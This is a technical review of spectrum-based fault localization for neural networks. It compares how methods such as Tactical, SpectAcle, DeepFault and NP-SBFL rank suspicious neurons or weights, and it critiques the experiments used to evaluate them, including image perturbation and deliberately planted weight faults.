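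Differences in run length can also bias the scores, though less obviously. Every criterion is met if the pattern occurs at least once, and a longer run offers more chances for that. Tactical examines passing runs to the end but failing runs only up to τ, and it does not correct for the difference. Suppose a neuron has a 5% chance of becoming active in any given second, whether or not the run is going to fail. The chance that it is active at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92 in a passing run of 50 seconds, but only 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 in a failing run that Tactical cuts off after 10 seconds. These expected shares give a Tarantula score of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.92) = 0.30. A neuron that is always active scores 0.5 and therefore ranks higher, although neither neuron is related to the failures. Cutting the passing runs at similar times would remove most of the bias.

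### SpectAcle: one entry for each time step

Lyu and colleagues rank weights with SpectAcle, which uses the same kind of tests and the same cut-off τ but fills in the spectrum at every time step instead of once per run. At each step, the *k* weights with the largest forward impact in each hidden layer count as executed.

A weight can therefore count as executed for part of a run. This preserves information that Tactical loses, because Tactical does not distinguish a pattern that occurs once from one that lasts the whole drive. However, the larger counts can give a false impression of certainty. Consecutive steps are nearly alike, so 500 steps from one drive are much weaker evidence than one step from each of 500 drives.

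Counting steps would also give passing runs more influence than failing ones, because failing runs stop early. SpectAcle corrects for this by multiplying each step of a failing run by *T*/τ, where *T* is the full length of a run. If the violation begins after 10 seconds of a 50-second run, each step counts as 5. Every run then contributes the same total to a weight's spectrum. The drawback is that when a violation comes very early, the run's total is based on only a few decisions. If the gap became too short after one second, each step would count as 50.

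This version treats all the steps before the violation alike. A second version gives more weight to steps close to the violation, using a Hamming window, a curve that engineers commonly use to smooth signals. The usual window rises and then falls, but SpectAcle uses only the rising half:

Ω(*t*) = 0.54 − 0.46 × cos(π*t*/τ)

Ω(*t*) is 0.08 at the start of the run, 0.54 halfway to the violation and 1 when the violation begins. Its average over this period is 0.54, because the cosine's positive and negative halves cancel. To keep the total contribution of each run the same, SpectAcle multiplies each failing step by Ω(*t*) × *T* / (0.54τ). The last quarter of the time before the violation then accounts for 44% of a failing run's contribution, and the first quarter for 6%. Steps in passing runs still count as 1 each.

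### The two-weight example

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the version without the Hamming window using a hidden layer of two neurons with one weight each. The system runs for four time steps. One test passes and the other violates the specification at step 2, so SpectAcle ignores step 3 of that test. With *k* = 1, only the weight with the larger forward impact (in bold in the table) counts as executed at each step.

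| Test | Weight | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | W1 | **0.7** | **0.9** | 0.6 | **1.1** |
| Passing | W2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.2 |
| Failing | W1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | not used |
| Failing | W2 | **0.4** | **0.9** | **2.3** | not used |

In the passing test, W1 has the larger impact at three steps and W2 at one. W1 therefore has *as* = 3 and *ns* = 1, and W2 has *as* = 1 and *ns* = 3.

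In the failing test, W2 has the larger impact at all three usable steps. The full run has four steps, so each of these three counts as 4/3. W2 therefore gets *af* = 3 × 4/3 = 4 and *nf* = 0, while W1 gets *af* = 0 and *nf* = 4.

The example uses the Jaccard formula:

Jaccard = *af* / (*af* + *nf* + *as*)

| Weight | *as* | *af* | *ns* | *nf* | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 / (0 + 4 + 3) = 0 |
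| W2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8 |

SpectAcle returns W2 as the suspicious weight. Without the rescaling, W2's score would be 3 / (3 + 0 + 1) = 0.75, so the rescaling makes little difference here. The Hamming window would make no difference, because W2 has the larger impact at every failing step and the steps still add up to 4.

The window matters when different weights have the largest impact at different steps of a failing run. Suppose W1 had the larger impact at step 0 of the failing test and W2 at steps 1 and 2. If every step counted equally, W1 would score 0.19 and W2 0.53. The window values at the three steps are 0.08, 0.54 and 1, which become 0.20, 1.33 and 2.47 after rescaling to a total of 4. With the window applied, W1's score would fall to 0.03 and W2's would rise to 0.76. This improves the ranking if the harmful decision came at step 1 or 2, but makes it worse if the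 decision came at step 0.

### What the cut-off assumes

Both methods ignore activity after τ in a failing run because it cannot have caused the violation and may result from it. But τ is only the latest time at which the harmful decisions could have been made. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact times are unknown, and the two versions of SpectAcle are based on different guesses about them.

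In a physical system, the consequence of a mistake can appear some time after the mistake itself. Suppose the car ahead drives at a constant speed, and the controlled car approaches it 10 metres per second faster and can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared. Slowing to the lead car's speed under full braking takes 10² / (2 × 3) = 16.7 metres of the gap. To stay 10 metres away, the car must therefore brake fully by the time the gap is 26.7 metres. If the network waits until the gap is 20 metres to brake fully, the gap still falls below 10.

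In this case, the network's decisions during the 0.67 seconds between 26.7 and 20 metres made the violation unavoidable. The network then braked correctly for 1.23 seconds before the violation began. SpectAcle counts all of these steps as failing, so the correct braking contributes almost twice as much as the mistake. If the violation begins 20 seconds into the run, the Hamming window hardly helps. It gives the last few seconds more weight than the first few, but its value is about 0.98 or more throughout both the delay and the braking, so it weights them almost equally.

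Weights that drive emergency braking could therefore rank high even if they are sound, much as neurons that respond to hard images can in a classifier. Tests that require hard braking and pass would reduce this effect, because they increase *as* for those weights.

The delay can be longer in other systems. Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues point out in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models* that a fault can spread through time and through the parts of a system before anyone observes misbehaviour, which may appear far from the fault's source. The specification can also add a delay. For example, the rule for the steam condenser, one of the plants in the experiments, requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The violation cannot begin before second 30, even if a bad command at second 5 caused it.

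The cruise control rule that allows five seconds for recovery also makes the cut-off τ hard to place. Suppose the gap becomes too short at second 20 and is still too short at second 25. The run was not in violation at second 20, because the car still had time to recover. A cut-off at second 25 includes the five seconds in which the network failed to correct the gap, while a cut-off at second 20 excludes them. Lyu and colleagues call τ the start of the violation episode, but they also describe it as the time when the run is shown to violate the specification, which fits second 25 better. They find τ with trace diagnostics, an existing technique that analyses the recorded signals to locate the violation.

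A run can also contain several violations. If the car comes too close at second 10, drops back and comes too close again at second 40, both methods use only the first ten seconds. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes a monitor that could help separate such episodes. At each instant, it reports whether the signal's current value is relevant to a violation, so it detects when an episode ends as well as when it begins.

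### Finding the decisions that mattered

Another approach is to identify the important decisions before looking inside the network. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) uses SBFL to rank a policy's decisions instead of neurons or weights. A policy is the rule by which a trained system chooses an action in each situation. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) describes a test of this ranking in which the experimenters kept the policy's high-ranked actions and replaced the low-ranked ones with random actions. If the simplified policy still performs well, the ranking has probably picked out decisions that matter. An engineer could then count forward impacts only at those steps.

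*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a controller's failures back to its training data. One variant discounts effects over time and, like the Hamming window, requires choosing how quickly relevance fades. Another variant follows effects through the plant's dynamics, so it can account for the delay between a command and its result.

The most direct way to find a cause is to change something and rerun the simulation. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, do this for a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they remove obstacles and repeat the drive to find a smallest set of obstacles sufficient to produce the same type of crash. An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the best explanation but is impractical with many obstacles, so they also developed a faster approximate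 search.

Their explanations concern the car's surroundings, not its network, but the same idea could locate harmful decisions. In the braking example, an engineer could replay the failing drive and replace the network's commands with full braking from a chosen moment. This would prevent the violation if braking started at a gap of 27 metres, but not at 26, which would show when the network's delay made the violation too late to prevent by braking. Each moment tested would require one more simulation.

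## Do inputs that excite top-ranked neurons fool the network more often?

Eniser and colleagues had no known faulty neurons to check DeepFault's rankings against, so they altered correctly labelled images to excite the top-ranked neurons and measured how many the network then mislabelled. They reasoned that a badly trained neuron passes on bad information, and that raising its output would make that information affect the label more. If so, exciting top-ranked neurons should cause more errors than exciting random ones.

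### How DeepFault alters an image

DeepFault starts with an image that the network labels correctly and a set of *k* neurons to excite:

1. For each neuron, compute the gradient of its output with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pixel, average the *k* gradients.
3. Multiply the average by a step size, 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. Limit the result to 10% of the pixel's range in either direction.
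4. Add the result to the pixel, keeping the new value within the legal range (0 to 1 for MNIST).

This is gradient ascent, although the published algorithm takes only one step. In this invented example, there are two neurons and the step size is 1:

| Pixel | Gradient, first neuron | Gradient, second neuron | Average | Change to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
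| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 2 reaches the limit. Pixel 3 stays the same although both neurons are sensitive to it, because brightening it excites one neuron and darkening it excites the other.

Such conflicts can keep some chosen neurons from becoming more active. In the MNIST networks, the altered images raised the outputs of 98% of the chosen neurons when *k* was 1 and 91% when it was 10. For CIFAR-10, the share was between 88% and 92%.

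### Top-ranked neurons against random ones

For each network, formula and value of *k*, Eniser and colleagues altered 100 images, ten from each class. For the random baseline, they altered 500 images over five runs. The network had classified every image correctly before it was altered, so an accuracy of 0.26 means the network mislabelled 74% of the altered images.

| Network | Fully connected hidden layers | *k* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random |
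|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 5 of 30 neurons | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST_1 | | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| MNIST_2 | 6 of 25 neurons | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MNIST_2 | | 10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| MNIST_3 | 8 of 20 neurons | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| MNIST_3 | | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR_1 | 4 of 128 neurons | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
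| CIFAR_3 | 1 of 512 neurons | 10 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On MNIST, inputs that excite top-ranked neurons fooled the network much more often than inputs that excite random ones, except when DStar selected a single neuron on MNIST_2, where they did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the results depend on the formula. With ten neurons selected on CIFAR_1, the inputs fooled the network on at least 80% of the images for Tarantula and Ochiai, 21% for random selection and 10% for DStar. With ten neurons on CIFAR_2, they fooled it on none of the 100 images for DStar, compared with 16% for random selection.

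Eniser and colleagues compared the results using Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random selection on all six networks at every *k*. DStar did so only on MNIST.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. With ten neurons on CIFAR_3, the network mislabeled 12% of the images for Ochiai and 9% for random selection. With samples of 100 and 500 images, that gap is smaller than its standard error of about 3.5 points, so the significance test probably used something other than the number of wrong labels, such as the loss. But with 50 neurons, the average loss was 0.04 for Ochiai and 0.48 for random selection. If that difference was significant, the random neurons did more harm.

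The samples are also less varied than the number of images suggests. DeepFault ranks neurons once per class, so when *k* is 1, the 100 images test at most ten different neurons.

### Why random selection gets worse as *k* grows

On MNIST_3, exciting one randomly selected neuron fooled the network on 61% of the images, but exciting ten fooled it on only 13%. With top-ranked neurons, the rate was 84% to 90% for one neuron and 87% for ten. The gap therefore grew almost entirely because random selection got worse.

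Averaging the gradients could explain this. Ten random neurons respond to different features, so many of their gradients point in opposite directions. The gradients of top-ranked neurons conflict less. When Eniser and colleagues altered MNIST images to excite only the top neuron, 78% to 90% of the top ten neurons had higher outputs, depending on the suspiciousness formula.

Averaging did not make the changes to the MNIST images much smaller, because nearly every pixel that changed moved by the full limit of 0.1. The published distances show this. If *n* pixels each change by 0.1, the total change is 0.1*n* and the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is 0.1√*n*. Tarantula's images had an average total change of 40.3, which gives *n* = 403, and a Euclidean distance of 1.97, which gives *n* = 388. The two estimates would differ much more if many pixels had moved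 by less than the limit. Eniser and colleagues say the limit rarely constrained the changes, which fits CIFAR-10 but not MNIST. The total change for random selection was 39.2, almost as large as Tarantula's.

Changing an image to excite ten neurons at once can raise each neuron's output less than changing it for that neuron alone, because the neurons' gradients may point in different directions. Suppose the ten gradients are independent and normally distributed, and every pixel moves by the full limit in the direction of the average gradient. Only about 60% of the pixels then move in the direction that raises any one neuron's output, and that output rises by 1/√10, or 32%, of what it would gain from an image altered for it alone. If the ten neurons respond to the same pixels, almost none of the gain is lost. Some of the ranking's advantage at larger *k* may therefore come from how similar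 the top-ranked neurons are, whether or not they are badly trained.

The results for a single neuron avoid this problem because there is nothing to average. The ranking still did better in eight of nine comparisons, by 19 to 43 percentage points. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the ranking contains real information, but it comes only from MNIST, since the smallest *k* for CIFAR-10 was 10. A fairer baseline at larger *k* would start with one random neuron and add the neurons whose gradients are most similar to its own.

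### Bigger changes and deeper neurons

On CIFAR-10, Tarantula changed the images more than random selection did. Its largest change to a pixel averaged 19.4 on the scale of 0 to 255, compared with 11.6 for random selection, and its total change was about a third larger. This may account for some of Tarantula's success there. If the averages are typical of CIFAR_1, larger changes cannot explain Ochiai's result on that network, because Ochiai changed the images slightly less than random selection did.

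Eniser and colleagues describe the average total change on CIFAR-10 as less than 0.03% of the maximum, but they seem to have swapped two columns of their table. The table gives a total change smaller than the Euclidean distance, which is impossible. Swapping the columns back gives Tarantula an average of 0.84%, so the images are still close to the originals, but less close than reported.

Eniser and colleagues observed that altered images were more likely to fool the network when the chosen neurons were in deeper layers, whose features have more influence on the label. DeepFault breaks ties in favour of those layers, so it could beat a baseline that ignored depth even if its suspiciousness scores were uninformative.

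They reply that they made the random neurons' distribution across layers resemble that of the top-ranked ones. This is a sensible control, but the published results have only one random baseline for all three formulas, so it cannot fit each formula equally well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR_3, most of DStar's neurons were in early layers, unlike Tarantula's, which may partly explain DStar's poor results. A separate baseline for each formula, with as many neurons in each layer as that formula selected, would remove the difference in depth.

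### NP-SBFL against DeepFault

Hashemifar and colleagues also used altered images to evaluate NP-SBFL, which selects top-ranked neurons in every layer. They replaced the single step with multi-stage gradient ascent, which works through the layers in order and alters the image at each stage to raise the outputs of that layer's chosen neurons. The objective also rewards high outputs in the earlier layers and penalizes differences between the layers' totals, so that raising one layer's outputs is less likely to lower another's.

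They used the same six architectures but many more images per result, between 7,066 and 9,631. They also tested NP-SBFL with single-stage ascent, which helps separate the effect of which neurons are chosen from the effect of how they are excited. The table gives the accuracy on altered images with Tarantula.

| Network | *k* | DeepFault | NP-SBFL, single-stage | NP-SBFL, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
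| MNIST_1 | 10 | 56.5% | 81.6% | 34.2% |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 71.9% | 68.4% | 35.1% |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 80.2% | 74.2% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR_1 | 50 | 49.5% | 77.7% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR_2 | 50 | 57.3% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR_3 | 50 | 86.4% | 65.2% | 30.6% |

Multi-stage NP-SBFL fooled all six networks more often than DeepFault. With single-stage ascent, NP-SBFL did better than DeepFault on four and worse on two. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new way of altering images, not from choosing better neurons. The advantage is also smaller at low *k*. With *k* = 1 on MNIST_1, DeepFault fooled the network more often, with accuracy at 38.2% compared with 47.5% for multi-stage NP-SBFL.

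Multi-stage ascent also changed the images more. On MNIST, its total change was 1.4 to 2.2 times DeepFault's, depending on *k*. Its largest pixel change averaged 44 to 47 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 25 for DeepFault. Its CIFAR-10 images were less natural by a standard measure. It lowered accuracy to between 20.2% and 43.0% on four other image datasets. On one of these, a set of faces showing emotions, the largest pixel change averaged 158, which could make an image hard for a person to label too.

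DeepFault fooled the network less often when Hashemifar and colleagues tested it than when Eniser and colleagues did. With one Tarantula neuron on MNIST_3, accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 16% in the earlier experiments. The activation function may be one reason, because Hashemifar and colleagues used ReLU instead of leaky ReLU. An inactive ReLU neuron has a gradient of zero, so a single gradient step cannot excite it. Tarantula gives high scores to neurons that are inactive on correctly labelled images, which are the images DeepFault alters.

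Hashemifar and colleagues report an average "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for multi-stage NP-SBFL with Tarantula and 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai, across the six networks and three values of *k*. The rate appears to be the share of the mislabelled images on which the suspicious neurons were active. It does not measure how often the network made mistakes. For example, DeepFault's rate with Ochiai and ten neurons on CIFAR_3 was 100%, although the network labelled 99.24% of the altered images correctly.

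The same calculation for all altered images, mislabelled or not, gives 96.92% for NP-SBFL. Its suspicious neurons were thus active about as often on all the altered images as on those that fooled the network, as one would expect from a procedure designed to activate them. Hashemifar and colleagues also found correlations of 0.90 to 1 between the two rates, but these are weak evidence about faults because the mislabelled images are a subset of all the altered images. Their comparison has no random baseline, so it cannot show that NP-SBFL selects better neurons than chance would.

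### Pushing images toward one label

Rashedi and Schupp also altered images to excite suspicious neurons, but aimed for a single target label. To save time and memory, they computed gradients only through the part of the network up to the one layer they had ranked.

On CIFAR-10, they altered 9,000 images from outside the target class, using five neurons and five steps. When they used a sub-model with 0.02% of the parameters of MobileNet V3, a compact image classifier, the network assigned the target label to 6.70% of the images. A sub-model with 36% of the parameters raised this to 60.22%. For SqueezeNet, another compact classifier, the rate rose from 6.25% to 22.90%.

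The lower figures are hard to interpret without a baseline of unaltered images or randomly chosen neurons. A network that picked among the ten labels at random would give the target label to 10% of the images. The figures rise with the larger sub-models, which fits the finding that deeper neurons have more influence, although the rankings also differed because they came from different layers.

Results on the simpler networks varied widely. On MNIST, when Rashedi and Schupp excited ten neurons, a fully connected network gave the target label, 0, to about 63% of the altered images. LeNet, a small convolutional network, did so for only 0.64% with ten neurons excited and 24.13% with 50. Stronger excitation sometimes lowered the rate. In another experiment with LeNet, increasing the number of steps from one to ten reduced it from 6.38% to 1.58%.

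Some of the successful attacks may not have been mistakes by the network. After ten steps, some digits altered for the fully connected network were "hardly recognizable" as the originals and looked more like a 0, so labelling them "0" may be reasonable. The resemblance also suggests that the chosen neurons responded to features of real zeros.

Rashedi and Schupp compared their method with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard attack that alters each pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss. They measured only time and memory. For 9,000 digits and a network with eight layers of 20 neurons, their method took 1.06 seconds and FGSM took 1.68. For 100 digits, their method took 1.02 seconds and FGSM took 0.02. When they generated 1,000 images for each of the two larger networks, their method used about a third as much memory as FGSM but took roughly 550 seconds in total,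 compared with 100 for FGSM.

Without success rates for FGSM, these results do not show whether suspicious neurons are a better guide than the loss. FGSM can also fool a network without identifying any faulty neurons, so success alone is not evidence that an attack has found one.

### Influence without a fault

Eniser and colleagues conclude from the low accuracies that the top-ranked neurons are insufficiently trained. But artificially raising the output of a well-trained neuron can also make the network misclassify inputs.

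Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 an output of 9 for "7" and 6 for "1". One neuron correctly responds to vertical strokes and has a weight of 2 to the output for "1". Another neuron is badly trained, and its weight to the same output is 0.4 when it should be 0. Raising the first neuron's output by 2 raises the output for "1" from 6 to 10, so the label changes. Raising the second neuron's output by 2 adds only 0.8, so the label stays right and the test would wrongly single out the first neuron as faulty.

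DeepFault may rank sound neurons like the first highly, because neurons that respond to hard images tend to score high. Many of the sevens that a network labels "1" probably look like ones, so neurons that detect features of ones would rank high for sevens. Altering a 7 to excite these neurons would make it more like a 1, and the label would often change. The ranking could then beat random selection by a wide margin even in a network with no badly trained neurons.

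The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that, in the MNIST networks, exciting a neuron with a high suspiciousness score can usually change the label more easily than exciting a random neuron. This makes suspicious neurons useful for generating difficult test images, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) do in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*. Their tool, SUNTest, alters images with changes such as noise, blurring and rotation, and keeps those that excite the suspicious neurons and differ from earlier error-causing images. They report that it found more errors, and more kinds of error, than existing generators, and that retraining on the images improved accuracy. A generator can achieve these results whether the neurons it targets are faulty or merely influential.

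### A control for influence

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pairing each top-ranked neuron with a low-ranked neuron from the same layer that has about the same influence on the network's outputs. They could measure influence as the average change in those outputs when the neuron's own output rises by a fixed share of its normal range.

Exciting a top-ranked neuron and an equally influential partner would not be enough to show that the top-ranked neuron is badly trained, because that test itself measures influence. A better test would weaken or adjust each neuron and check the effect on new images. If the top-ranked neurons are badly trained, changing them should correct more errors than changing their partners, without spoiling more correct answers.

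Guo and colleagues made part of this comparison. They reversed the signs of the weights associated with suspicious neurons, covering 10% to 60% of the neurons in a layer, and measured the network's error rate. The error rate should fall if these neurons mainly contribute to mistakes, and rise if they are influential but sound. They found that SUNTest located suspicious neurons better than existing methods by this measure. Adding a comparison group of less suspicious neurons with similar influence would show whether suspiciousness explains the improvement.

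A neuron can influence a network's answers without contributing much to a fault. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) ranks neurons with Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a group, instead of a hit spectrum. Adjusting the top-ranked neurons repaired unwanted behaviour much better than adjusting random or bottom-ranked ones. Changing the bottom-ranked neurons could lower ordinary accuracy without repairing much.

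## Do the rankings find weights that were deliberately changed?

Experiments that excited suspicious neurons could not separate faulty neurons from merely influential ones, because nobody knew which neurons were faulty. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on controllers by changing a few weights themselves. A ranking succeeds if it returns the changed weights or the neurons they belong to.

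### How to plant a fault

The experiments used small controllers for four simulated machines: adaptive cruise control (ACC), an engine's fuel supply (AFC), a steam condenser (SC) and a water tank (WT). Every controller passed all 100 of its tests before the changes. For each weight, the procedure was:

1. Replace the weight with a random value between the lowest and highest weights in the trained controller.
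2. Run the 100 tests again.
3. Keep the changed controller if it passes 10 to 90 of them. Otherwise try another value, up to 20 times, and then give up on that weight.

The last step guarantees both passing and failing tests, which the formulas need. When Lyu and colleagues tested Tactical, their method for ranking neurons, they used the trained range unchanged. For SpectAcle, which ranks weights, they moved each end of the range outwards by half its absolute value, so a range of −2 to 3 would become −3 to 4.5. In both cases they wanted values that ordinary training might have produced.

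To create controllers with several faults, the researchers merged controllers that each had at least one, and kept the result only if it passed fewer tests than either original. This excludes faults that cancel each other out. For Tactical, they produced 3,504 controllers with one to three faults. They used 716 of these to choose Tactical's settings and the other 2,788 to measure its performance. For SpectAcle, they produced 6,067 controllers with one to five faults.

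Nearly all the changed weights lie between hidden layers. For example, three hidden layers of 15 neurons have 2 × 15 × 15 = 450 weights between them, which is the total Lyu and colleagues report for such a controller. Tactical has to find the neuron that a changed weight leads into. This is a hard test for a score based on activation, because a bad incoming weight can cause failures even when it makes the neuron inactive.

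### What random selection would score

For each faulty controller, Lyu and colleagues took the top *s* parts of the ranking and calculated the share of the planted faults that appeared among them. The detection rate is the average of these shares over all the faulty controllers. Longer lists contain more faults, so the researchers averaged the detection rate over every list length up to 20% of the parts. The scores below are these averages.

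A random list of *s* weights out of *n* contains any given planted fault with probability *s*/*n*, however many faults there are. Averaged over lists of 1 to *S* weights, this probability is (*S* + 1) / (2*n*). With 450 weights, the lists contain 1 to 90 weights, so random selection should score 91/900 = 0.101. With 18 weights, the lists contain 1 to 3, so it should score 4/36 = 0.111. The published random scores are between 0.097 and 0.111.

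A perfect ranking would score slightly less than 1, because a list of one or two parts cannot contain three faults.

### How well activation finds changed neurons

Tactical can use any of eight criteria to decide whether a neuron was active during a test. Lyu and colleagues tested the criteria on 12 cases, each pairing one controller with one rule. The table summarizes the published scores, which are averaged over seven formulas.

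| Criterion | Mean of the 12 cases | Lowest | Highest | Cases below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive change | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Instant activation | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Monotonic increase | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Persistent activation | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Instant top-*k* | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Negative change | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Persistent top-*k* | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 |
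| Monotonic decrease | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 2 |

All eight did better than random selection overall, and Lyu and colleagues classify the differences as large. Positive change did significantly better than each of the others. But its average lead over instant activation is only 0.01, and it did worse in three of the 12 cases. Instant activation is the closest equivalent to DeepFault's criterion, since it requires only that the output exceed a threshold at some moment. Tactical could therefore detect most of what it does without looking at how outputs change over time.

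All the scores at or below chance come from two cases. For the smaller cruise controller, under the rule that allows five seconds to recover a safe gap, instant activation scored 0.085, persistent activation 0.084 and monotonic decrease 0.091. For the larger condenser controller, instant activation, positive change and negative change each scored 0.0997, and monotonic decrease scored 0.0995. The three identical scores suggest that those criteria marked the same neurons as active in the same tests. If most neurons were active in every test, those neurons would have equal counts and their order in the ranking would be arbitrary. Instant top-*k*, which can mark only a few neurons per layer at any moment, scored 0.17 on the same controller.

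A very low threshold makes such ties more likely, but the lowest of the three thresholds, at the bottom of the range of recorded outputs, did best for all four criteria that use a threshold. Lyu and colleagues suggest that higher thresholds are too strict. The shortest time interval, half a second, was best for four of the six criteria that use an interval, but the positive change criterion worked best with 1.5 seconds.

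They chose these settings on the 716 controllers they had set aside. The separation is incomplete, because merged controllers reuse the same single faults and many of those faults probably occur in both groups. This overlap is unlikely to have raised the scores much, because there were only a few settings to choose from.

Larger test suites also improved detection. Lyu and colleagues used positive change and Tarantula, and increased the suite from 20 to 100 tests in steps of 20. Each step brought a significant but small improvement.

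### Does forward impact find more?

The SpectAcle experiments allow a more direct comparison between activation and contribution. In the simpler version, a weight counts as active if its forward impact is above 0. In a ReLU network, this roughly means the neuron feeding the weight is active. All the weights leaving that neuron then tend to have the same counts, so the method can hardly distinguish between them. In the full version, only the *k* weights with the largest forward impact in each layer count as active.

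The table compares the two versions on 13 cases. The "limit" rules forbid any violation, while the "recovery" rules allow a short one. Both versions count time steps close to the violation more heavily and use Kulczynski2, the formula Lyu and colleagues found most effective here. Kulczynski2 is the ordinary average of the failing share and *af* / (*af* + *as*). For the full version, *k* is 20% of the number of weights that ever had a positive forward impact.

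| Controller and rule | Weights | Faulty controllers | Any positive impact | Top *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC#1, limit | 200 | 467 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| ACC#1, recovery | 200 | 712 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ACC#2, limit | 450 | 534 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| ACC#2, recovery | 450 | 752 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| AFC#1, limit | 450 | 447 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AFC#1, recovery | 450 | 584 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| AFC#2, limit | 675 | 427 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
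| AFC#2, recovery | 675 | 515 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| SC#1 | 300 | 159 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| SC#2 | 675 | 128 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| SC_R | 18 | 27 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| WT#1 | 50 | 477 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| WT#2 | 450 | 838 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The top-*k* version averages 0.31 over the 13 cases. The version that counts every positive impact averages 0.19, or 0.18 if all the time steps before a violation count equally. Changing *k* affects the average less than removing the cutoff does. The averages for *k* at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are 0.29, 0.31, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.25.

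The advantage varies across cases. On ACC#1 with the limit rule, counting every positive impact did no better than chance, while top-*k* scored twice as high. On ACC#2, the simpler count did clearly better with the recovery rule, scoring 0.27 to top-*k*'s 0.15, and the two were about equal with the limit rule.

The two highest top-*k* scores also come from the cases with the fewest faulty controllers, SC#2 and SC_R. If every faulty controller instead of every case counts equally, the averages are 0.26 for top-*k* and 0.19 for any positive impact. Forward impact still does better, but the gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06.

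Giving more weight to the steps just before a violation raised the top-*k* average only from 0.305 to 0.308. This version did better in 63% of all comparisons and worse in 32%, but it did worse more often than better on each of the three condenser controllers. Under the condenser's rule, a violation can begin long after the mistake that caused it, so emphasizing the last few seconds could give more weight to the wrong decisions.

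Forward impact also takes longer to compute than activation. For an average case, simulating the 100 tests took 312 seconds, calculating the forward impacts 190 seconds, and counting and scoring 42 seconds.

### Most returned weights are sound

Lyu and colleagues also measured the false discovery rate, the share of the weights returned by a method that they had not changed. It is high for any method when the lists are long and there are few faults. If three of 450 weights are faulty, a list of 90 contains at least 87 that are not. Averaged over lists of 1 to 90 weights, even a perfect ranking would have a false discovery rate of 0.86.

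| Controller and rule | Top *k* | Random | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC#1, recovery | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| ACC#2, limit | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| AFC#2, limit | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SC#1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| WT#1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| SC_R | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The rate is above 0.9 in all 13 cases except WT#1 and SC_R, the two smallest controllers. In most cases, it is much closer to the rate for random selection than to the minimum.

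The figures for the two small controllers, WT#1 and SC_R, are probably too low. The faulty versions of WT#1 have an average of 2.9 changed weights out of 50, so a random list of any length should be about 94% wrong, not 76% as published. All the published figures for random lists fit a calculation that measures the area under the curve from a list of one weight to a list of just under 20% of the weights, but divides it by the full 20%. This lowers the result by 20% for WT#1 and 44% for SC_R, but by at most 5% for the other controllers.

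Correcting for it raises the top-*k* rate to about 0.87 for WT#1 and 0.62 for SC_R. The corrected figure for SC_R also agrees better with its detection rate of 0.60, since a false discovery rate of 0.34 would be almost the theoretical minimum and would require nearly perfect detection.

### Planted faults may be unusually easy to find

The procedure for planting faults favours influential weights. The 13 SpectAcle cases have about 5,000 weights, but only 574 single changes met the requirement that 10 to 90 tests pass. For about nine in ten weights, no value the experimenters tried met it. Many of these weights probably had too little influence for any single change to make ten tests fail. A ranking by influence alone could therefore beat random selection without using the test results.

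The changed weights also tend to be large. Suppose 450 trained weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. They would range from about −3 to 3, and their absolute values would average 0.8. A random value from that range would average 1.5 in absolute value, and one from SpectAcle's wider range would average 2.25. Larger weights have higher forward impact, so a changed weight may often be in the top *k* just because of its size.

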